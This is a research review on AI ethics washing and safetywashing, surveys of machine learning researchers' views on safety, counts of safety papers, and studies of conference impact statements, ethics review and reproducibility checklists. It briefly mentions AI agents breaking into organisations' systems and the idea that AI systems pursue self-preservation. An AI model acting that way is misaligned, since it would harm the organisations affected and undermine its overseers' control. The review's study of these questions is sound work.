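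Wagner objects to restating legal rights as ethical principles. The European Commission planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asked why it didn't simply enforce those rights. A person can go to court over a right, but not over a company's failure to follow a guideline.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of the 52 experts the Commission appointed to draft those guidelines. Twenty-three of the experts came from companies, and only four were philosophers. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, another participant, Ursula Pachl, said that the head of the industry association Digitaleurope had the term "red lines" removed from the text. The association's head declined to comment.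 A section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had warned about extremely intelligent systems, was also dropped.

In extracts from a newspaper article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger called the guidelines "deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject.

A vague norm lets a company gain a reputation for responsibility without taking real precautions. Suppose that reputation is worth 10 units to the company, real precautions cost 6, and a statement of principles costs 1. If outsiders can't tell which companies have taken precautions, the statement leaves a company 9 units ahead and the precautions only 4. If outsiders can check, the statement earns nothing and precautions become the better choice. Outsiders can't check compliance with a norm such as "take safety seriously", because nobody can say what would break it. Such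 a norm needn't leave the public worse off than no norm, since without one the company might have done nothing. It does harm when legislators or customers accept the statement and stop asking for more, which Metzinger thought was happening.

People worried about catastrophic risk later applied the idea to their own field. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) begins with the example of Chevron, which spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on advertisements about it. Scholl expected that as alignment gained money and prestige, more companies would present their work as helpful to it. One start-up, for example, had called training models to use every software interface in the world the "safest path to general intelligence". One commenter remembered hearing the term among AI ethics researchers in 2018. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) describes methods such as concentrating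 on whichever kind of safety is convenient, or using the word "safety" for other qualities that the public wants in a model.

Transformer describes a version in which executives warn that AI could be catastrophic, then present their own company as the responsible one that has to build it first. In this version, the sales pitch works better as more people accept that AI is dangerous.

The charge is hard to prove. A factory's emissions can be measured, but researchers disagree about which work makes AI safer, so critics can accuse any company whose approach they dislike. A company that advertises its work on biased outputs as "safety" misleads people if the word means preventing catastrophe, but not under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broader definition.

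Hendrycks answered Scholl with a proposal for making the norm less vague. He and his colleagues had started attaching an "X-Risk Sheet" to their papers, a questionnaire on how the work reduces existential risk and whether it also advances capabilities. A commenter compared it to the safety forms that psychology students fill in before an experiment, and said most students did what they had planned anyway and adjusted the form just before the deadline. The commenter feared that researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel obliged to say something.

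Woodside replied that people can at least argue with a written claim, whereas an author can adjust a spoken one to suit each listener. But he said he would be "a bit worried" if every conference required the sheets, and preferred to ask for them only from authors who claim to work on safety or want safety funding. That norm would cover far fewer researchers than a field-wide one, in order to avoid empty answers.

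Individuals can mislead themselves in the same way. Another commenter had left a well-paid job for a traineeship on AI in the European Parliament, and later decided that the work had only looked like a contribution. The commenter had heard colleagues defend weak projects as "field-building" or as a way to "create better norms", and wanted people to be more sceptical of anything whose direct effects aren't promising. Woodside thought people were already too quick to apply that suspicion, since indirect effects are often large. His example was a billionaire funding safety research with money from a cryptocurrency exchange, evidently FTX, which went bankrupt four months later.

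The critics of ethics washing mostly want binding rules. Wagner would also accept ethical frameworks that meet six conditions, including independent oversight, early involvement of the people affected, and a clear statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law. Metzinger asked for enforceable rules made through a democratic process, but he also proposed field-building paid for with public money, so that companies wouldn't control it. He wanted 12.5 per cent of the EU's investment to go to a European ethics hub and a teaching network across all European universities, to train "a whole new generation of experts".

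Metzinger objected to the $7.5 million that the Technical University of Munich had taken from Facebook for an AI ethics centre, telling Times Higher Education that nobody believed the company was sincere. Christoph Lütge, who headed the centre, answered that it had no obligations to Facebook and that outcomes matter more than motives. Lütge's answer would be stronger if outsiders could see what the centre had changed.

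Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies use ethics as a façade but thinks their critics have overreacted. In Bietti's view, some critics now equate moral philosophy with ethics boards and public relations, and so reject a way of judging whether policies are good, including the regulations they favour. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) still asserts that companies typically hire ethicists to approve their latest projects but refuse any change that would slow development or reduce profits.

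### Whether norms lead or follow

A more basic objection is that sincere norms don't do much either. Robin Berjon uses the word "ethicswishing" for the belief that anyone who understands technology and is committed to being ethical is equipped to build technology for social good. People who believe this have too much faith in good intentions, but they aren't deceiving the public.

The economics paper *Incentives and Ethics* analyses the "replacement logic", the thought that if one person refuses a questionable task, somebody else will do it. In its model, a company behaves more ethically than its owners would like if and only if the people working for them earn rents, meaning more than the minimum needed to keep them. It isn't obvious that AI researchers earn such rents, because although they are very well paid, rivals might pay them nearly as much. Competition doesn't always hurt more ethical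 firms in the model. They tend to have a smaller share of the market when prices are constrained, but a larger one when the market sets them.

People who hold this view would change what companies are allowed or paid to do. Ruthenis lists laws that force large laboratories to spend part of their budget on safety, a requirement that a safety committee approve very large sales of cloud computing, and limits on the supply of specialised chips. Holly Elmore, interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, would educate the public so that voters press governments to regulate. She thought the safety movement had relied too much on back-room influence, and cited its part in founding OpenAI and Anthropic as an example. Software engineers would add secure defaults, which prevent an error whether or not the programmer cares about it.

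Specialists are divided on where to put effort. Eight of 17 interviewees emphasised technical solutions when asked what the safety community would have done in a world where it had prevented a catastrophe. Seven emphasised regulation, and six emphasised spreading a safety mindset and safety tools among developers. Two said they were unenthusiastic about regulation. The sample wasn't representative, and interviewees who didn't mention an approach hadn't necessarily rejected it.

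Incentives can also be used without changing any law. Ruthenis would offer the industry safety problems of the kind it already prefers, with measurable progress, separable tasks and some prospect of profit. The essay assumes that there are 49 other AI researchers for every one who works on safety, based on a figure Ruthenis doesn't fully trust. If two-fifths of those others worked on such problems and each made 5 per cent as much safety progress as a specialist, total safety progress would roughly double (0.4 × 49 × 0.05 ≈ 1).

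Ruthenis disagrees with Hendrycks and Woodside, who want safety research to avoid advancing capabilities. Ruthenis would accept research that advances capabilities as fast as the researcher's alternative work would have, provided it also helps safety. This standard recruits more people, but it also gives companies an easy way to relabel ordinary product work as safety research.

Advocates of norms can reply that laws don't enforce themselves. Ruthenis concedes that campaigners may get badly targeted bans full of loopholes, and that mandatory oversight is useless if the safety committees consist of yes-men. Committee members who are willing to say no have to learn somewhere what a responsible developer does, and legislators who want to require good practice need engineers who can describe it. Wagner himself later wrote a paper with Sylvie Delacroix on how ethics and regulation could support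 each other.

The two views predict different sequences of events. If norms follow incentives, developers should change their conduct soon after a new rule, tool or customer demand arrives, and only later come to see the new conduct as normal. If norms change first, researchers should start to expect a practice of one another, and companies should then adopt it before anyone makes them.

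## How far safety ideas have spread among machine learning researchers

Katja Grace has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 through her research project, AI Impacts. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the latest results in September 2026, although the researchers had answered in December 2024. One question was how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. The survey defined this as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities, with examples ranging from making models easier to interpret to studying existential risk.

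### Support for more safety research

Grace's team writes individually to every author it can find from certain venues, which were NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, and six venues from 2023 onward. In 2019, a different team asked machine learning researchers a similar question for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend.

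The table compares that survey with the AI Impacts rounds reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The figures for the latest round come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| When researchers answered | Respondents | Response rate | Want safety research prioritised more |
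|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 47% |
| 2019 (different team and wording) | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

Nearly all of the rise in support came early. AI Impacts kept its questions almost identical, and support rose 22 points between 2016 and mid-2022, then only 3 more by the end of 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and much public argument about extinction. The 2019 survey suggests that most of the change had happened by then, although its more appealing description of safety may have raised the figure.

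Answers to this question are also hard to compare across years, because "more" means more than at present. If companies and governments doubled their spending on safety and researchers thought that was enough, the percentage wanting more would fall even though no one cared less about safety. If support stays near 70 per cent while safety research expands, researchers may want a larger total than before.

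Researchers can endorse safety research in a survey without giving anything up. Respondents to the 2016 survey read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70 per cent thought he had identified at least a moderately important problem, but 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Portfolio reports that in the latest round, 34 per cent of respondents said a slower pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 34 per cent chose a faster pace and 29 per cent the current one. About twice as many researchers wanted more safety research as wanted slower progress.

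These questions are all about society or the future, not about what researchers expect of one another. To find out whether safety has become a norm, a survey would have to ask respondents whether they would think less of a paper that ignored an obvious hazard, or whether they think their colleagues would.

### What researchers have heard of

In the 2019 survey, researchers rated their familiarity with AI safety from 0 (hearing of it for the first time) to 4 (had worked on it), and reported moderate familiarity on average. The definition of AI safety was so broad that anyone who had tested an image classifier on blurry photographs could truthfully report some familiarity.

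Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. With so few respondents, the 21 per cent figure could be off by about 8 points in either direction even if the sample had been random.

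Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the fewest safety concepts, and concluded that anyone explaining AI safety should start with its basic ideas. That may be right, but people who find the subject unconvincing also have little reason to read about it, so teaching them the concepts might not change their minds. Field's result is better evidence that fewer researchers know the arguments behind safety research than share the general concern.

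### Who answers, and what the surveys ask

In 2024, AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about one in ten. It kept 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is.

In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), about 40 per cent of respondents in 2023 put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, calculated in a comment on the paper that if such people were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be only about 20 per cent.

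In 2024, 72% of survey respondents supported safety research, outnumbering the rest by about 2.6 to 1. If the whole field were evenly split, that result would require supporters to be about 2.6 times as likely as other researchers to respond. Non-response could explain the entire rise in support since 2016 only if supporters' willingness to respond, relative to other researchers', had nearly tripled. That is possible, since the response rate halved, but it would be a large shift.

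AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that the bias is so large, mostly using data from 2023. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents so that people without strong views would take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit in irritation when extinction came up. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as in the full sample.

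This last check makes it unlikely that committed safety advocates produced the headline figure. It can't rule out that researchers who find the subject silly deleted the email, because everyone who completed the survey at least tolerated the subject. AI Impacts is also defending its own work here, though it does publish evidence of uneven participation. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often but gave higher estimates of risk, so their underrepresentation would lower the result.

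The survey also misses many of the people whose habits matter most. According to Portfolio, the team behind the latest round thinks staff at frontier labs are probably under-represented, because their companies now publish less at the venues the survey samples from. Recent interviews don't fill this gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series in which the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented.

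Wording can change the results even more than the choice of sample. In 2024, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, and the team doesn't know why they are 56 years apart.

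Researchers also respond differently when a question names a risk. When AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. AI Impacts points out that this second survey had a response rate of 4 per cent. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction a real possibility and worry more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information, while 46 per cent were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals.

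Results from one group don't carry over to another. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it in 2023, but only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, but nobody has yet measured well whether this changed researchers' minds. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which almost 40 per cent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. This is only slightly more than the 34 per cent who preferred a slower pace in 2024, but the questions differed, and a sample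 of 103 has a margin of error of more than 9 points.

### Safety papers as a share of the field

Every total below depends on what qualifies as a safety paper. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and terms for stages in a system's life. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from eleven influential ones. After reading them, they kept 383, excluding papers that weren't mainly about AI, had no clear motive of making it safe, or applied only to a very particular use.

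Only about one paper in seven turned out to be about safety when read carefully. A count based on keywords alone could be several times too high, even with a generous definition of safety.

The number of papers in the final set grew faster each year from 2016. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that the spread of deep learning caused part of this growth, but they don't test that. They also sorted the papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as training data with wrong labels. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI system would accept correction and what it might do if it could alter its own code.

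Statisticians and machine learning researchers worked on noisy data long before anyone promoted AI safety. If papers on noisy data count as safety research, much of the apparent spread of safety ideas is work that would have existed anyway. Excluding them leaves few safety papers, partly because the review focused on peer-reviewed literature and left out web forums and most preprints, where alignment researchers often publish.

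Growth in safety research also has to be compared with growth in machine learning as a whole. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) that safety papers increased by 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022 but made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. Over the same years, submissions to the NeurIPS conference rose by about 220 per cent, from 3,240 to 10,411. Safety research grew faster than the conference, but much of its increase reflects the growth of the whole field.

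Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counts papers on "responsible AI", a category that includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety and security. The number of these papers at leading AI conferences rose by 29 per cent, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. Over the same period, the total number of papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rose by about 35 per cent, from 6,619 to 8,907. The comparison is rough because the Index also covers other conferences, but it gives no sign that responsible AI's share of papers grew.

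### Who writes papers with whom

The number of safety papers could grow because more ordinary practitioners write them or because a separate community of specialists gets bigger. Co-author lists can help distinguish these explanations. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between safety and ethics researchers, so contact between them depends on a small number of people.

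Some separation would appear even if authors chose their partners at random. With two groups of equal size, half of all pairs would be from the same group. If one group made up 80 per cent of authors, the figure would be 68 per cent (0.8² + 0.2²). The 80 per cent that Roytburg and Miller found is therefore more striking if the groups are similar in size. The concentration of links among so few papers is stronger evidence of a divide.

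They compare safety and ethics researchers, however, and the spread of norms depends more on contact between either group and everyone else. A better measure would follow authors with no earlier safety papers and record how many co-write one, whether they write another, and whether their other work changes.

People seem to be entering the field from outside. Transformer reported that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with safety mentors, had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. She and Sarah Wiegreffe have also written that demand for supervisors pushed some language-processing academics towards interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Academics who move for these reasons do publish on safety, but they may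 leave if students and funding go elsewhere.

### What caused the change

Stated support for more safety research had already reached 69 per cent before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so neither its release nor the public warnings that followed can explain the rise. Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning about AI in public in May 2023, and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which he and Yoshua Bengio signed, came out later that month. The NeurIPS workshop and social in the CAIS cost model also came too late to have contributed.

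In 2016, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date was nearly the same in 2022, at 2059, but moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the next. ChatGPT, or the progress behind it, seems to have convinced many researchers that powerful AI was closer. But the share who wanted more safety research changed by only one percentage point between 2022 and 2023.

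Early field-building could explain the change in survey answers between 2016 and 2022, since donors and a few academics were already funding students and organising workshops. But during those years researchers also showed that small changes to an image could fool the best classifiers, journalists exposed biased algorithms, and companies put deep learning into products used by millions of people. Any of these could have led a researcher to tick "more". The surveys didn't ask respondents why they held their views. AI Impacts also draws a new sample each time, so the results can't show whether individuals changed their minds or new people with different views joined the field.

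The causes are even harder to separate for careers and publications after 2022. CAIS ran events for researchers and also published the statement on extinction. Someone who applied to MATS in 2024 may have used ChatGPT, watched an interview with Hinton and noticed that companies were hiring for safety teams. MATS trained its participants, but some of them would have entered the field without it.

MATS rejects most of its applicants, so its organisers could make the kind of comparison CAIS suggested by tracking the last people they admitted and the first they rejected. Suppose that 10 per cent of each group had published on safety before applying, and that two years later 40 per cent of those admitted and 30 per cent of those rejected had done so. The programme's effect would be 10 percentage points, because the other 20 points of the admitted group's increase would have happened without it.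 The organisers of a conference workshop could survey views before and after it, as the Harvard study did for a single event, provided they also surveyed applicants who did not get a place.

To measure the effect of ChatGPT or of Hinton's warnings, AI Impacts would need to survey the same researchers every year, including some in subfields that language models had barely affected. Company hiring may be the easiest influence to isolate, because job advertisements have dates and papers list their authors' employers. These records could show whether researchers usually wrote their first safety paper before or after a company hired them to do safety work.

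## Whether conference requirements change research

The influence of a conference rule is easier to study than that of ChatGPT or Hinton's warnings, because the rule starts on a known date and applies to everyone who submits a paper. Researchers can compare papers from before and after, and have done so for requirements to discuss a paper's effects on society and to share code or report the details others need to repeat an experiment. A biology journal has also tested a reporting requirement in a randomised trial.

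### From a proposal to a checklist

In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers should expect every paper to discuss the harm its results might do as well as the good. They hoped this would alert the field to risks and encourage research on reducing them. NeurIPS held a workshop on ethical and social questions that year, but authors did not have to attend.

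In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every submission to include a broader impact statement covering positive and negative consequences, although researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that this did not apply. The organisers sent mixed signals about how much the statement mattered. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the conference's FAQ page ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. About 9 per cent of submissions had no statement, but NeurIPS required one in the final version of every accepted paper.

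The 2021 program chairs replaced the separate section with a checklist. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, report that the chairs had concluded, partly from a survey of authors, that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. Most of the checklist's questions were about reproducibility and good scientific practice, and one asked whether the paper discussed negative effects on society.

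NeurIPS still uses a checklist in 2026, and authors can still answer "no". ICML made an impact statement compulsory in its 2024 instructions, but supplied a stock sentence that authors could copy if they saw nothing unusual to discuss. ICLR has invited authors to add an ethics statement without requiring one. Authors can comply with each of these rules without analysing the consequences of their work.

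### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 language model, was 4,337 words long. Ashurst and colleagues counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements. They judged that 185 papers, or 10 per cent, had in effect opted out.

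Opting out was most common in theory (25 per cent) and optimisation (24 per cent), and rarest in applications (2 per cent) and work on the social aspects of machine learning (1 per cent). The requirement clearly got people to write statements, since three-quarters of the theorists wrote one even though the conference had given them an easy excuse not to. However, authors tended to emphasise the positive. On average a statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and of "negative" 3.6 times, and synonyms of "strength" about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation".

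Word counts can't distinguish a serious analysis from a perfunctory one, so Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements chosen at random. One analyzed how the paper's method might affect parole decisions. Others named a whole field that the research might influence but didn't explain how, or said that the consequences would depend on the application and were therefore hard to discuss. Some listed only benefits. Many described a technical effect, such as greater robustness, without saying what it would mean for anyone outside the laboratory.

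In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 people, 37 of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Most of those who submitted had spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement. More than three-quarters believed that reviewers had ignored it, and almost 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another valued the requirement because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through mailing lists and social media, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented.

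Authors who think nobody will read their statements have little reason to spend long on them. Some took the time anyway, and Ashurst and colleagues count their reflections as a benefit of the policy. They also warn against judging the policy by its first year, when authors had few examples to follow.

### What happened when the statement became optional

A year of compulsory impact statements does not seem to have made them a research norm. In 2020, when the conference required them, about 90 per cent of accepted papers made a real attempt at one. In 2021 the conference only encouraged them. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched that year's papers and appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found statements in 768 papers, or 32.9 per cent.

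The search may have missed some papers that discuss societal impact. The researchers read 12 of the 1,566 papers that contained none of the search phrases and found no discussion of societal impact, but that sample is too small to rule out that the true share of papers discussing it was nearer half. On either figure, many authors stopped discussing societal impact once they were allowed to.

The reason a third continued is less clear. Impact statements were new to NeurIPS in 2020, so few of these authors would have written one without some prompting. But the 2021 checklist included a question about negative impacts and guidance on answering it. Their statements could reflect a habit formed in 2020 or simply the checklist's reminder.

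The 2021 guidelines asked authors to concentrate on harms and discuss how to reduce them. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements and found that only 26 proposed a way of reducing a harm, while 5 described one that the authors had carried out. If the sample is representative, about 4 per cent of all papers at the conference proposed a remedy in a statement, and fewer than 1 per cent reported carrying one out. In one of the five, the authors noted the environmental harm of training large models and cited their own more efficient algorithm as the remedy, though they might well have developed it anyway for its efficiency.

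Authors more often placed the problem elsewhere. In 14 per cent of statements they warned of malicious users, and in 18 per cent they warned against using the method for the wrong task or in the wrong conditions. Some left it to practitioners to take "care", without explaining what that would involve. In a paper on clustering (sorting data into groups), the authors acknowledged that such methods raise problems of fairness and privacy, but expected theirs to add nothing new to those problems. In 8 per cent of statements, authors wrote that theoretical work has no effect on society.

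Some of these claims are reasonable. A mathematician who proves a theorem about clustering can't foresee every use of it, and one paper may add very little to a risk that a whole subfield creates. But if every author in the subfield argues this way, nobody deals with the risk. Liu and colleagues suspect that writing such statements could strengthen researchers' belief that the consequences are beyond their control. They didn't test this, which would have required surveying the same authors before and after they wrote their statements.

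### Ethics reviewers

NeurIPS also began sending some papers to ethics specialists. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, by Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), describes the first round, in 2020. Technical reviewers could flag a paper that worried them, and the program chairs passed flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of advisers. Of the 13 papers passed on, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed a problematic dataset.

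Most of the papers that the advisers saw were rejected or altered, a much stronger effect than the impact statements seem to have had. But the advisers saw only 13 papers, about one in every 730 submissions. The published figures also don't show that ethics was the reason for all four rejections. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021, which seems to conflict with the 2020 call for papers.

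In 2021 NeurIPS used ethics review far more widely. Liu and colleagues examined the 96 public reviews, which covered 50 papers, and reported that 215 other papers, all rejected, had ethics reviews that their authors kept private. This doesn't show that ethics review caused the rejections, because NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of submissions anyway.

Ethics reviewers recommended adding text to the paper in about two-thirds of reviews, and taking something out in only 6 per cent. They asked for steps to reduce a harm in 27 per cent of reviews, about half as often as they asked authors to identify or discuss one. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and agreed to at least some of the suggestions in every reply.

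Occasionally an ethics review changed the research itself. One group had used 80 Million Tiny Images, an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn, and explained that a paper at ICLR 2021 had used it too. When the ethics reviewer objected, the group promised to switch to another dataset. Researchers copy choices like this from published papers, so a reviewer who stops one bad choice may prevent later ones. However, the conference verified promised changes only when it had made acceptance conditional on them.

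Reviewers were less willing to challenge established practice. In another case, an ethics reviewer discussed two very large image collections whose use might be ethically questionable, but called them "reasonably established datasets" and thought it wrong to hold a single set of authors responsible for using them. This is fair to the authors, but it makes a practice harder to challenge once enough people have adopted it.

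Prunkl and colleagues give an example from computer networking. In 2015 the SIGCOMM conference received a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers, without asking them, to test which websites they could reach. After a long debate, the programme committee published the paper with a statement at the front about the ethical controversy. The researchers on the committee had no shared standard to apply, and an ethics review struggles to establish a norm, though it can enforce one that the field already has.

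### Code sharing without compulsion

NeurIPS had more success in getting authors to release their code. In 2018 it only allowed them to attach code to their papers. In 2019 it announced that it expected, but did not require, code by the final-version deadline for accepted papers that reported experiments with a new algorithm. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of papers with code rose from under 50 per cent in 2018 to 74.4 per cent in 2019.

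Authors had raised serious objections: some worked with confidential medical or financial data, companies had proprietary software to protect, and some experiments needed so much computing power that few people could rerun them even with the code. The policy allowed for all these cases. Authors from industry often withheld their code at first and released it after acceptance.

Releasing code can also help its author. Other researchers can build on a method more easily when they don't have to rewrite the code, and those who build on it tend to cite it. Pineau and colleagues found that reviewers gave higher scores to papers whose authors reported providing code at submission. This may be because careful researchers are more likely both to share code and to write good papers, but an author who notices the pattern still has a reason to share. Reviewers noted in 5,298 reviews that a paper came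 with code. They reported looking at the code in 2,255 of these reviews and finding it helpful in 1,315.

The increase cannot all be attributed to the policy. Code sharing was already spreading, and ICML reached a code-sharing rate of 67 per cent in 2019 by encouraging authors to share code and promising to consider it in its decisions. There was also no comparison group of authors under the old rules. Pineau and colleagues add that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved research quality.

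Shared code might make results more reliable. Pineau and colleagues cite Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce the results of 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5 per cent. When the original authors helped, the figure was 85 per cent, and when they didn't reply it was 4 per cent. This suggests that many attempts fail because the paper leaves out something that code could supply. But the gap may also arise because authors who trust their results are quicker to answer.

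As part of the same programme, NeurIPS held a round of the reproducibility challenge that Pineau had started at ICLR. Teams from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 accepted papers, often because a professor had assigned it as a course's final project. NeurIPS reviewed 84 of their reports. The students gained practice in checking other people's work, and some of the papers got an independent test that ordinary peer review does not provide.

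### Checklists on paper and in practice

Pineau and colleagues also introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, which authors had to fill in. For 87 per cent of submissions, authors reported clearly defining the statistics they used, yet for 36 per cent they answered that error bars, which show how much a result varies, did not apply. Authors reported providing code with about 40 per cent of submissions, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5 per cent of those papers. Some reviewers may have overlooked a link, but the gap is large enough to make self-reported compliance doubtful.

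Conferences on natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with human language) adopted a similar checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses from four conferences. It compared the responses on ten items with a sample of 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand, and found that authors reported eight of the ten more often than in the 2018 sample.

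That comparison probably overstates the checklist's effect, because one side relies on authors' own claims and the other on somebody else's inspection, a limitation Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that answers differed by only 2.2 percentage points on average between the four conferences, and concluded that any improvement had stalled after the checklist's introduction.

Their data also contain a sign of box-ticking. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but papers with "yes" for every item did worse than this trend predicted, probably because some authors had clicked "yes" all the way down. Reviewers still accepted 28.9 per cent of the papers that presented new data without sharing it or describing how it was collected, compared with 39.4 per cent of papers overall.

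A randomised trial avoids the problem of comparing different years. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports one. The ARRIVE guidelines, which many journals endorse, list what a study on live animals should report, such as how the researchers chose the number of animals. Between March and June 2015, the journal PLOS ONE randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to its usual process or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist.

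Authors in the checklist group received an email saying that their paper could not proceed until they had listed the page where they addressed each item. If they didn't, the editors asked a second time and then let the paper through anyway. Nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts. Authors, academic editors and reviewers didn't know that a trial was under way.

PLOS ONE accepted 672 papers, 340 from the usual process and 332 from the checklist group. (The abstract gives the total as 762, apparently with two digits swapped.) Trained assessors then scored each paper on the 38 parts of the guidelines without knowing which group it was in.

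No paper in either group met all 38 items. That was a very demanding standard, but the results on individual items were little better. The median paper satisfied 36.8 per cent of the relevant items in the ordinary group and 39.5 per cent in the checklist group. Only the description of how the animals were kept showed a statistically significant improvement, from 52.1 to 74.1 per cent. Roughly nine in ten authors in the checklist group completed the form, and restricting the analysis to them made no real difference to the results.

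The item that improved covers facts such as temperature, lighting and food, which researchers already know when they submit and can add in a sentence. Blinding means that whoever measures an outcome doesn't know which treatment an animal had. Researchers have to arrange it before taking the measurements, so if they didn't, they can only report its absence at submission. About 19 per cent of papers in each group reported blinding. More papers in the checklist group reported whether the researchers had assigned animals to treatments at random (42 per cent against 29 per cent), but Hair and colleagues did not formally test that difference.

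Some items were also hard to check, even for the trained assessors. They agreed closely on whether a title named the species, but no better than chance on whether a paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. An editor could not have enforced that last item consistently.

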